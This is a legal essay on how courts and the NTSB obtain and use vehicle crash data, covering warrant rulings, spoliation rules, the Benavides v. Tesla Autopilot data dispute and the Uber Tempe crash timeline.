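The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, and police generally need a warrant unless an exception applies. State courts disagree about whether reading an EDR is a search.

In *People v. Diaz* (2013), the California Court of Appeal held that police did not violate a driver's Fourth Amendment rights by downloading her car's recorder data without a warrant. Denning's *Obtaining and Admitting Evidence from a Vehicle's Black Box* recounts that officers downloaded the data from the wrecked car in their impound lot more than a year after the fatal crash. The court reasoned that the driver had no privacy in her speed and braking because anyone on the road could have seen them.

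Four years later, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Worsham* (2017). Police had downloaded the data from a car's recorder 12 days after a crash that killed a passenger. They applied for a warrant four days later, but it was denied because they had already done the search. The court held, by two votes to one, that the driver had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the data. It reasoned that the recorder held more than a bystander could observe, that the data were hard to extract and interpret, and that the Driver Privacy Act supported the owner's claim. The dissenting judge replied that a recorder is nothing like a phone full of photographs and passwords, and that this one held no location history.

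In *Mobley v. State* (2019), the Supreme Court of Georgia avoided the privacy question. Officers at first thought that a Corvette had caused a fatal collision by pulling out in front of Victor Mobley's Dodge Charger. An investigator then got into the Charger, plugged in a reader and found that the car had been travelling at nearly 100 mph. The court held that physically entering a car to obtain information is a search, however private or public the information may be. It also held that a warrant issued the next day to seize the car's data recorder did not make the data admissible. The ACLU called this the first such ruling by a state supreme court.

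The prosecution had argued that the data might be lost if officers waited, but the recorder had locked the crash data because the airbags had deployed. The court left open whether an emergency could justify a warrantless download on different facts. The case for an emergency would be stronger after a crash in which the airbags did not deploy. Even then, officers who have safely cut the power will struggle to explain why they could not wait for a warrant.

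In *State of Missouri v. Anthony West* (2018), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the exclusion of data downloaded from a truck's engine computer. A trooper testified that the driver had agreed to the download, but his original report did not mention this. He added it nearly two years later, giving the time as 12:15 p.m. The download was stamped 11:18 a.m., on a computer whose clock nobody regularly checked. The trial judge could not find that the driver had consented, and the appeal court relied on the same trespass reasoning that Georgia later adopted. A second download at the tow yard the next day also undermined the claim of urgency.

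Harper (2020), in *Automobile Data Recorders and the Future of the Fourth Amendment*, found only six opinions by October 2019 on whether retrieving data from a car's recorder is a search. Four courts held that it was, and two held that it was not. The two were the California court in *Diaz* and the Georgia appeals court in *Mobley*, where only one of three judges took that view and the state supreme court later reversed the decision. That left *Diaz* with little support from other courts, though California police could still rely on it.

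More recent disputes concern what a warrant must contain. The State Bar of Michigan's summary of *People v. Johnson* (2025) lists a challenge to a recorder warrant and the good-faith exception, which allows courts to admit evidence if police reasonably relied on a defective warrant. In New Jersey, a defence *Brief in Support of Motion to Suppress Data* objects that a trooper copied a Jeep's recorder under a warrant for a physical search of the car. Williams, a police lieutenant, describes separate warrants for the EDR and the infotainment unit, a sensible precaution. Waiting for a warrant does not necessarily mean losing the data. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office (2020) describes a case in which an officer obtained a recorder warrant about three weeks after the crash.

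The trespass reasoning does not apply when police obtain a log from the manufacturer's server, because they never enter the car. This limit will matter more as cars upload more data. Police may still need a warrant, particularly for location history, but a court would have to base that requirement on privacy law.

### When the chain breaks

A gap in the chain of custody usually reduces the weight of evidence rather than making it inadmissible, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). The party offering the evidence has to meet only the lower threshold in Rule 104(b) to show that it is genuine. If nobody signed for a recorder during one night in a locked police store, but its seal is intact and its serial number matches the photographs from the scene, the jury will almost certainly hear the evidence. The other side can still argue that the missing signature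 makes it less reliable.

The result could be different if a repair shop removed recorders from two cars of the same model and put them in unlabelled boxes. Courts generally want a fuller chain for items that look alike or are easy to alter. The ignition count or the recorded force of the impact might still show which recorder came from which crash. If nothing does, a jury could only guess, so the judge should exclude both recorders.

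A gap in the chain of custody can also undermine the expert's opinion. If someone restored power to the driving computer during the missing hours, the file may be incomplete even if it came from the right car. An opinion based on that file must still pass the stricter test in Rule 104(a). If a party caused the loss of data, the court may treat it as spoliation.

Williams warns prosecutors that courts could exclude data that has been mishandled. But Daily and colleagues found in 2008 that when courts had rejected EDR data, it was usually because of a procedural failure such as the lack of a search warrant. In *Mobley*, the Georgia court excluded the speed reading without finding any fault in the copy. Courts generally exclude evidence for lack of a warrant only in criminal cases, so the families of the two people in the Corvette might still have been able to use the same data in a civil suit.

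## When the manufacturer controls the data

A lawyer for the driver who hit the parked truck may have a perfect copy of the car's memory and still be unable to find the entry showing when the steering assistance switched off. The file may open only in the manufacturer's software, or the manufacturer may have an uploaded copy that the lawyer doesn't know about. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over its data and penalise it for disobeying, but the order achieves little if the manufacturer replies, honestly or not, that it has none.

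### Where the control comes from

The federal rule that makes event data recorders readable with commercial tools does not cover driving-system logs, so each manufacturer chooses its own format and field names. An entry such as "mode 3" means nothing without a key, and its meaning may change with the next software update. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawsuit over the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, Tesla said a magistrate judge had told it to supply a glossary with its log data. The plaintiffs still complained that some of the data arrived in an unsearchable and unusable format, according to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

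Some records also require the manufacturer's software to interpret. Tesla can turn a car's data into an "augmented video", which combines the camera footage with what the car's software was detecting and planning. An outsider who has the data but not Tesla's software for converting it must build a substitute.

Data on a server are even harder to get, because outsiders can't see what arrived, where the company stored it or when it will be deleted. The deletion date can easily pass before anyone sues. The first plaintiff in *Benavides*, for example, filed her case three days before the second anniversary of the crash. The people who know which database to search are usually the company's engineers. A lawyer can question a company representative under oath before trial, but has to know enough to ask about the right database.

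Manufacturers often regard their log formats and software as trade secrets, and a judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see them. This can help plaintiffs, since a company has less reason to fight a request if its competitors won't see what it discloses. But a lawyer who learns how to read a company's logs may be unable to tell the lawyer in the next case. Judges can also seal court papers, including their own rulings. The judge in *Benavides* issued her main ruling on the missing data under seal. She later told the clerk to put three pretrial motions on the public docket, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*.

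### From a request to an order

Federal discovery covers only relevant data that are worth the cost of producing. A request can specify a format, but if it doesn't, the company must supply the data either as it ordinarily keeps them or in a reasonably usable form.

If the company refuses or gives an incomplete answer, the lawyer can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order the company to produce the data. If the company disobeys the order, Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to treat disputed facts as proved, bar the company from using certain evidence, or hold it in contempt. The most severe sanction is a default judgment, in which the company loses without a trial on whether it was at fault.

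If the driver's lawyer asks for "the crash video" and the manufacturer has never made one, the company can truthfully say that no such video exists, even if it has all the data needed to make one. A better request would cover everything the car sent after the crash, the server's record of receiving it, and any later deletion. The lawyer should also ask how the company searched, including which databases it checked and which identifiers it used.

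### When the data are gone

A company must keep evidence that it knows, or reasonably should know, is relevant to a lawsuit that has begun or that it can reasonably anticipate, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of a California ruling. A letter from the injured person's lawyer clearly creates this duty. A fatal crash followed by a police request for data probably does too, but a minor collision with no complaint may not.

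The rules on preserving data require reasonable steps, which for a manufacturer would normally include suspending automatic deletion for the car in question. They "do not demand perfection", Magistrate Judge Grewal (2016) wrote in *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC*.

Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic information in federal cases. It applies only if the company should have kept the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. What the judge can do next depends on why the loss occurred. Applied to an uploaded log from the car in the example, the rule works roughly as follows:

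| What happened to the log | What the judge may do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| A routine schedule deleted it before anyone could foresee a lawsuit | Nothing |
| Staff forgot to suspend the schedule after a lawyer's letter, and the loss hurt the driver's case | Take steps no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
| Someone deleted it so that the driver could not use it | Presume that it was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or enter a default judgment |
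| Someone deleted it, but an expert recovered the same log from the car | Nothing, though other rules may still apply |

An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2015 introduced the strict test for harsh penalties. Before then, some federal courts could tell a jury to assume that lost data was unfavorable to the party that lost it, even if the loss was negligent. Allman (2020) describes the change to an "intent to deprive" standard as the amendment's biggest effect on electronic evidence.

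In a lawsuit against the car-parts retailer AutoZone, a U.S. District Court found that the company had spoliated evidence and harmed the plaintiff's case, but it did not find intent and so could order only the milder measures. In *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), a company failed to preserve irreplaceable data. Sidley reports that the judge found prejudice but refused to tell the jury to draw an adverse inference, again because there was not enough proof of intent.

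WeRide, a self-driving company, sued a self-driving start-up called AllRide. The night before a court conference, AllRide disclosed that it had left an auto-delete setting running on its email server, which had destroyed emails across the company from before mid-March 2019. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) reports that the judge struck the answers of AllRide and two individuals and entered default against all three. WeRide had relied on Rule 37(b) and the court's inherent power as well as Rule 37(e), so the case does not show that a forgotten auto-delete setting is enough by itself to lose a lawsuit.

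There is a sound argument for requiring intent before a court instructs jurors to assume that a lost log was unfavorable to the manufacturer. A log destroyed on purpose was probably damaging, but one deleted on a routine schedule could have helped either side. After a routine deletion, the instruction might give the plaintiff a better case than the real log would have. Without an intent requirement, large companies would also have to keep almost everything indefinitely to be safe.

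An objection to Rule 37(e)'s intent requirement is that the manufacturer usually controls the evidence of its intent too, such as server access records and its engineers' testimony. A company that carelessly loses a damaging log may end up better off than if it had preserved it. Rule 37(e) applies only in federal court. State courts have their own spoliation rules, and some penalize carelessness more harshly.

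### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S towards a T-junction on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. But McGee was pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph.

McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the junction. The Tahoe struck the couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone," and said he had been looking down.

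The logs recorded much that McGee could not have seen. Judge Beth Bloom set out the mostly undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert, without recording a reason.

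McGee had also received a visual alert 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking, but they agreed that Autopilot remained engaged to some degree as the car approached the junction.

The car's records also contained evidence against both the driver and the company. In three months of ownership, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", Tesla's term for lockouts imposed when a driver ignores the system's warnings. He often got round the lockout by stopping, shifting into park and driving off with Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

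### The snapshot

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer gathers its data into a package called a collision snapshot, compresses it and sends it to the company. In the crash that Thadani and Siddiqui describe from court records in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car did this within minutes. Tesla's server automatically confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking marks a file for deletion, but its contents generally stay in memory until the computer writes something else in the same place. Witnesses testified that this procedure was standard for Teslas.

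The police asked for data within a month. Corporal David Riso, a homicide investigator with the Florida Highway Patrol, testified that when he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, the lawyer told him to write a letter instead and what to put in it. Tesla then supplied call logs and other infotainment data but not the snapshot, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. The article is openly hostile to Tesla, though it quotes the trial transcript at length.

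In June 2019, Riso took the car's media and Autopilot computers to a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables. The same lawyer had arranged the visit. A technician connected the media computer to another Tesla and copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive. Riso testified that the technician, before handing the drive back, told him the data were corrupted.

The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla eventually withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had sent data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that starting the computer had put the snapshot at risk. The patrol kept both computers for the next five years.

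### Five years of looking

Benavides Leon's sister, Neima Benavides, sued Tesla in April 2021 on behalf of the estate, and Angulo sued the following year. In May 2023, the plaintiffs began asking Tesla for crash data and an augmented video. Tesla searched its servers and found diagnostic logs and video from the forward camera, but it said the snapshot had never arrived.

At a hearing in March 2024, the magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further log data and augmented videos that existed. The parties could not agree on how to put this instruction in writing, so there was no formal order. Back in court in May, Tesla said it had already produced everything. It later argued that the March hearing had concerned logs and videos but not the snapshot. Judge Bloom was not persuaded by this distinction because Tesla needed the snapshot to make the video.

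In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the highway patrol. Their consultant, a self-described hacker known online as greentheonly, had spent years copying data from damaged Teslas. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected strongly, and the parties agreed to let him work from a forensic copy instead.

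That October, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened the copy on his laptop while the plaintiffs' lawyers watched. Within minutes he found data that the car had marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole package, and he used it to make an augmented video. Tesla's engineers, who took part in a joint inspection of the computers on October 30, had extracted more log data but not the snapshot.

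Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers from the start. Electrek dates the admission to May 2025, after the plaintiffs subpoenaed server logs, but Judge Bloom had already recorded it in her order of April 14.

The recovery depended on luck. The police had kept the computers, nobody had overwritten the relevant memory, and the plaintiffs found someone who could read it. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not recover it from a car that crashed today. Without the car's copy, the plaintiffs would have had little evidence to challenge Tesla's statement that it had received nothing.

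### Mistake or concealment

Tesla based its explanation on how it files uploads. Its system first lists each package in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer. It then unpacks the package and spreads the files across a storage system under a second ID, the trip ID. Tesla said it had searched for both IDs, found neither, and reasonably concluded that the car had not sent the package.

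Tesla said it had never encountered this problem before. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the snapshot, because it helped show that McGee was to blame. Tesla offered to pay the plaintiffs' costs and said it would not oppose giving them more time.

The plaintiffs alleged a deliberate cover-up that began with the police investigation. They said Tesla had steered Riso away from the snapshot, tried to delete it from both the server and the car, and wrongly claimed that Autopilot was off before the crash. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team gave them some support, testifying that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database.

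That testimony seems hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data all along. Both could be true if someone deleted the package or its index entry while the unpacked files survived elsewhere. This would also help explain why Tesla's searches failed, but not who made the deletion or why, and Judge Bloom's order does not settle either point.

The plaintiffs asked the judge for a default judgment or, failing that, a ruling that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. She considered the request under Rule 37(b). She did not mention Rule 37(e), presumably because the data had turned up. To get a default judgment, the plaintiffs had to show that Tesla had acted wilfully or in bad faith, that its conduct had harmed their case, and that a lesser penalty would not be enough.

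Judge Bloom accepted that Tesla could have searched more carefully, but she did not find "sufficient evidence" that it had meant to avoid producing the data. She was also not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld information or tried to destroy it. The delay had not harmed the plaintiffs' case on the merits, since they had all the data three months before trial, but they had lost time and money because of what she called Tesla's "negligent failure" to find evidence it already had. She ordered the company to pay the fees and costs, including those of lawyers and experts, reasonably related to producing, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video.

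In a later statement to the court, Tesla said the court had found no cover-up. This slightly overstates the ruling, which was that the plaintiffs had not proved one. Tesla's account is plausible for a company that stores vast amounts of data, and indexing failures are much more common than conspiracies. The argument that Tesla had no motive to hide the snapshot is weaker. The snapshot helped Tesla by showing how inattentive McGee was, but it also showed that the car had detected the people and the Tahoe without sounding an alert.

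A Florida state judge took a far harsher view of Tesla's conduct in a different lawsuit, which involved missing test reports rather than crash logs. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the order of October 23, 2025, which found that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard of two discovery orders from 2023. Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of test material four days before the hearing. According to Electrek, the company had earlier said that it could not locate the reports, but one of its own witnesses testified that people could find them easily by clicking on links. The judge called Tesla's claim "not credible". The order is not evidence about the Key Largo data, but it shows that a court can find intent behind a failed search when testimony indicates that the material was easy to find.

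### Two readings of one video

The jury in *Benavides* watched the augmented video that greentheonly made. In one frame the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead, and in a later frame it detects a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. The software also plans a path straight through the spot where the couple are standing.

At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet per second, so these distances correspond to about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The table adds the other figures from the case, assuming that the speed stayed the same throughout:

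| Event or claim | Distance from impact | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| McGee could have had a clear view of the junction, as he conceded | At least 1,000 feet | At least 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | Over 3.8 seconds |
| A frame in the video shows a detected vehicle | About 170 feet | About 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot aborted | About 150 feet | About 1.65 seconds |
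| A frame in the video shows a detected pedestrian | About 116 feet | About 1.3 seconds |

Tesla's lawyer said the video clearly showed that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

The distances in the video do not by themselves support Tesla's argument. A driver needs perhaps 1.5 seconds to react to a sudden hazard, and a car braking hard from 62 mph on a dry road needs roughly 180 feet to stop. The total is nearly 320 feet, almost twice the distance at which the video shows the Tahoe. Tesla's better evidence was McGee's concession about the view. A driver watching the road would not have needed a warning from the car about the junction, and would have had many seconds to slow down.

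The same arithmetic also weakens the plaintiffs' case. A warning at 170 feet would have come too late for McGee to stop, although he might have slowed a little or swerved. At 350 feet an alert driver could barely have stopped in time, but McGee was reaching for something on the floor and would probably have taken longer to react. The argument about a collision warning therefore depends more on the radar claim than on the frames the jury saw.

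The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on that road at all, regardless of when the car detected anything. Electrek reports that Moore found a flag in the car's map data marking the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering. If so, the car had data that justified warning McGee or disabling automatic steering long before it reached the junction.

One side can be right that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash while the other is right that the car could have done more to prevent it. The video shows what the software had detected and what it planned to do. No one can determine from a log whether a reasonably safe car would have responded differently, because that is a question about design.

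### The verdict and the data

In August 2025, the jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The division of fault was less of an obstacle to recovering damages because the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would recover nothing.

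The data dispute took up much of the trial. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified about nothing else. By Tesla's account, Judge Bloom eventually ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. She also refused to give the jury a corrective instruction.

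Tesla's legal argument is reasonable, because the design-defect claim concerned whether the car was unreasonably dangerous when Tesla sold it, and a failed server search years later could not affect how safe it was then. The plaintiffs answered that a company may hide data about its product because it knows the product is defective. The strength of that inference depends on the evidence that Tesla hid data, which the judge had found insufficient to justify the sanctions the plaintiffs wanted.

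How much the dispute influenced the jurors is unknown. According to Tesla's motion, Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the jury had based the punitive damages on a cover-up. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact". Both were guessing, and each was associated with one side of the case.

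In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two outside experts emphasised Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Neither suggested that the alleged deletion had angered the jury, though one stressed that he had not yet been able to read the trial transcripts.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where business groups and three states have filed briefs supporting the company.

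*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that Florida law does not make a manufacturer liable for a reckless driver's misuse of a car, and that the punitive award is excessive. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed. If the court upholds liability, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

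## How crash investigators obtain and use logs

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* spent more than a year asking Tesla for crash data before their own experts recovered it from the car. The NTSB can get data much more easily, because it can demand evidence without suing and usually has the manufacturer's engineers helping it. But it investigates only selected highway crashes, so it would probably not investigate the crash of the driver who hit the parked truck.

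### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,500 accidents a year, most of them in aviation. It can't keep an expert on every company's software, so it appoints companies and public agencies as "parties" that lend it technical staff. These staff report to the NTSB and can't hold legal or litigation roles, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*.

Investigators work in groups, each covering a subject such as vehicle automation or human performance. The head of each group writes a factual report, and the parties in the group check it for accuracy. The reports then go into a public docket, which anyone can read online. Parties take no part in the analysis, but they can submit proposed findings, which also go into the docket. The Board's members decide the probable cause at a public meeting.

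The NTSB's procedural rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) let investigators copy records, take possession of wreckage and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce. The agency alone can decide when and how anyone extracts data from the evidence. In an NTSB investigation, the agency rather than a Tesla service centre would have decided whether to start up the Autopilot computer from the Key Largo crash. Investigators can also extract the data themselves, as they did after the crash in Spring, Texas.

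Trade secrets are less of an obstacle for the NTSB than for parties to a lawsuit. The agency may publish a company's confidential information that it needs to support a key finding, as long as it gives the company at least ten days' notice.

The agency can't punish a company for selling a dangerous car, and under the 2022 rules the maximum civil penalty for obstructing its work was $1,850. Threatening to remove a company's party status is more useful, because that status gives the company early access to the evidence and a chance to correct the factual reports.

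One objection to this arrangement is that the manufacturer helps establish the facts about its own product, while the injured person's lawyer has to wait for the docket. Party representatives must certify that they are not there to prepare for litigation, but the NTSB form they sign acknowledges that the facts they learn may be used in a lawsuit. The arrangement is hard to avoid while only the manufacturer can explain its logs. It works best when the parties have different interests, as Uber and Volvo did in Tempe.

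### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle traveling at about 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental automated driving system had been driving the vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, for the previous 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the system, was in the driver's seat.

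Uber, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation became parties to the investigation. The group that examined the automation had only three members: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo.

Uber gave investigators a summary of the relevant events from the driving-system log. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the investigators also asked for a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which they used to build a timeline. A company decides what is relevant enough to include in a summary, so a playback gives investigators a chance to notice something the company left out. They still depended on Uber to produce the playback.

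The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
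| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, but partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software judges a collision imminent and holds back braking for one second |
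| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | None recorded | Vasquez takes the steering wheel, which switches the system off |

### Why the software did not predict her path

The software first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, which left plenty of time to slow down. But it did not detect that she was crossing the road, because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

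Suppose an object is 20 feet to the left of the car's path and, one second later, 16 feet to the left. The two positions show that it is approaching at 4 feet per second and will reach the car's path in another four seconds. If the software relabels the object between the two readings and discards the first one, it has only the second position, which isn't enough to determine whether the object is moving.

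The software instead relied on assumptions about how each kind of object behaves. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. After an object had kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software assumed that it was following its lane. Under both assumptions, the software failed to predict that Herzberg would move into the car's path until she was nearly in it.

The software never labeled Herzberg a "pedestrian". That label might have helped, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement if it kept the label long enough. The NTSB attributes the missing label to a design that did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators said they routinely encountered such people.

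Uber's design also determined what happened in the last 1.2 seconds. To avoid braking violently at false alarms, the software waited one second after detecting an emergency before braking, and did not alert the operator during that second. If braking within its limits still could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

The speeds in the log imply that the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the wait began. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to engage, and if that took 0.3 seconds, the car would have hit her at roughly 20 mph instead of 39. Hard braking at that point might have saved her life, even though the software had already lost more than four seconds.

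The labels in the log record the software's inferences, which were wrong. Those errors made the labels more useful to the NTSB, which wanted to know what the software had inferred and why it failed. The labels would have been no use as evidence of what was in the road without the video and the physical evidence.

### Checking the log against other evidence

Volvo's control modules recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. Investigators compared the overlapping data and found that the vehicle's movements matched those in Uber's log. The match is good evidence that the logged speeds were right, but it does not verify the labels, which existed only in Uber's system. The Volvo module that logs driver-assistance activity recorded nothing, because Uber's system switched off Volvo's driver assistance whenever it was driving.

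Other records contradicted Vasquez's account. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that, just before the crash, she had been using the tablet that controlled Uber's system. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The crash happened at 9:58 p.m., and records that Tempe police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59.

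Investigators couldn't tell from a streaming record whether anyone was watching, so they used video from a camera facing the driver's seat, part of a separate monitoring system that Uber had installed. Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it, so she was looking down during nearly all the events in the table.

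Uber supplied the cabin video along with the log, although the camera was independent of the driving system. The streaming records came from outside Uber, so they would have been stronger corroboration than the video if investigators had suspected Uber of tampering with its data. Nothing in the NTSB's report suggests that Uber altered any data.

Video can also mislead. In the front dashcam footage, Herzberg emerges from the dark about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was much better than in the footage. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

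Both companies also ran simulations. Volvo found that its factory braking system, which Uber had switched off, would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber found that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. These results deserve some caution, since each company was testing its own product and Volvo's model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could run alongside its own.

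The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### The case against Rafaela Vasquez

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. Her lawyers said she had been listening to the show rather than watching it, and had been looking at work messages on another phone.

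The log would have helped both sides at a trial. Prosecutors could have used it to show that Herzberg was detectable for more than five seconds and that Vasquez reacted only at the last moment. The defence could have used it to show that the software had detected something during that time but did not alert Vasquez until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Herzberg's husband and daughter had settled with Uber within two weeks of the crash. No jury decided in either case how much the log proved, although it is probably the most closely studied driving-system log of its time.

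### What a jury may see

Federal law bars anyone suing over a crash from showing the jury the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, "no part of a report of the Board" about an accident may be admitted or used in a civil lawsuit for damages arising from it.

The agency interprets this ban narrowly. Under Part 835 of its current regulations, the ban applies to the Board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, but there is no statutory bar to using factual reports, including those by the heads of the investigative groups. A lawyer could therefore offer the *Vehicle Automation Report*, with its full timeline, as evidence, but not the final report, which repeats the timeline and explains what went wrong. The factual report would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules of evidence.

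The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) explains that the ban keeps the Board out of private lawsuits and from unduly influencing them. NTSB employees may testify about facts they observed but may not give expert opinions. Without these limits, a jury might adopt the Board's finding of probable cause, even though the Board does not apply the legal tests for negligence or a defective product. Companies might also be less frank with investigators if their admissions could reappear as official findings in a damages suit.

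There are two decent criticisms of this arrangement. First, it doesn't fit the statute's wording very well. Flightwatch, an aviation lawyer's newsletter, calls that wording "clear and unambiguous" and contrasts it with the regulation's separate treatment of factual reports. Second, lawyers can't always rely on the regulation's distinction. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The side defending the report had argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible. An expert is safer working from the underlying data and the factual reports in the docket.

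The second criticism is that an injured person may have to pay an expert to repeat an analysis that a public agency has already published, an expense that a manufacturer can afford much more easily. Manufacturers have used the ban. After the 1989 air crash in Sioux City, Iowa, General Electric and United Airlines asked the court to exclude the NTSB's report, which the plaintiffs wanted to use to support punitive damages (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, N.D. Ill. 1991).

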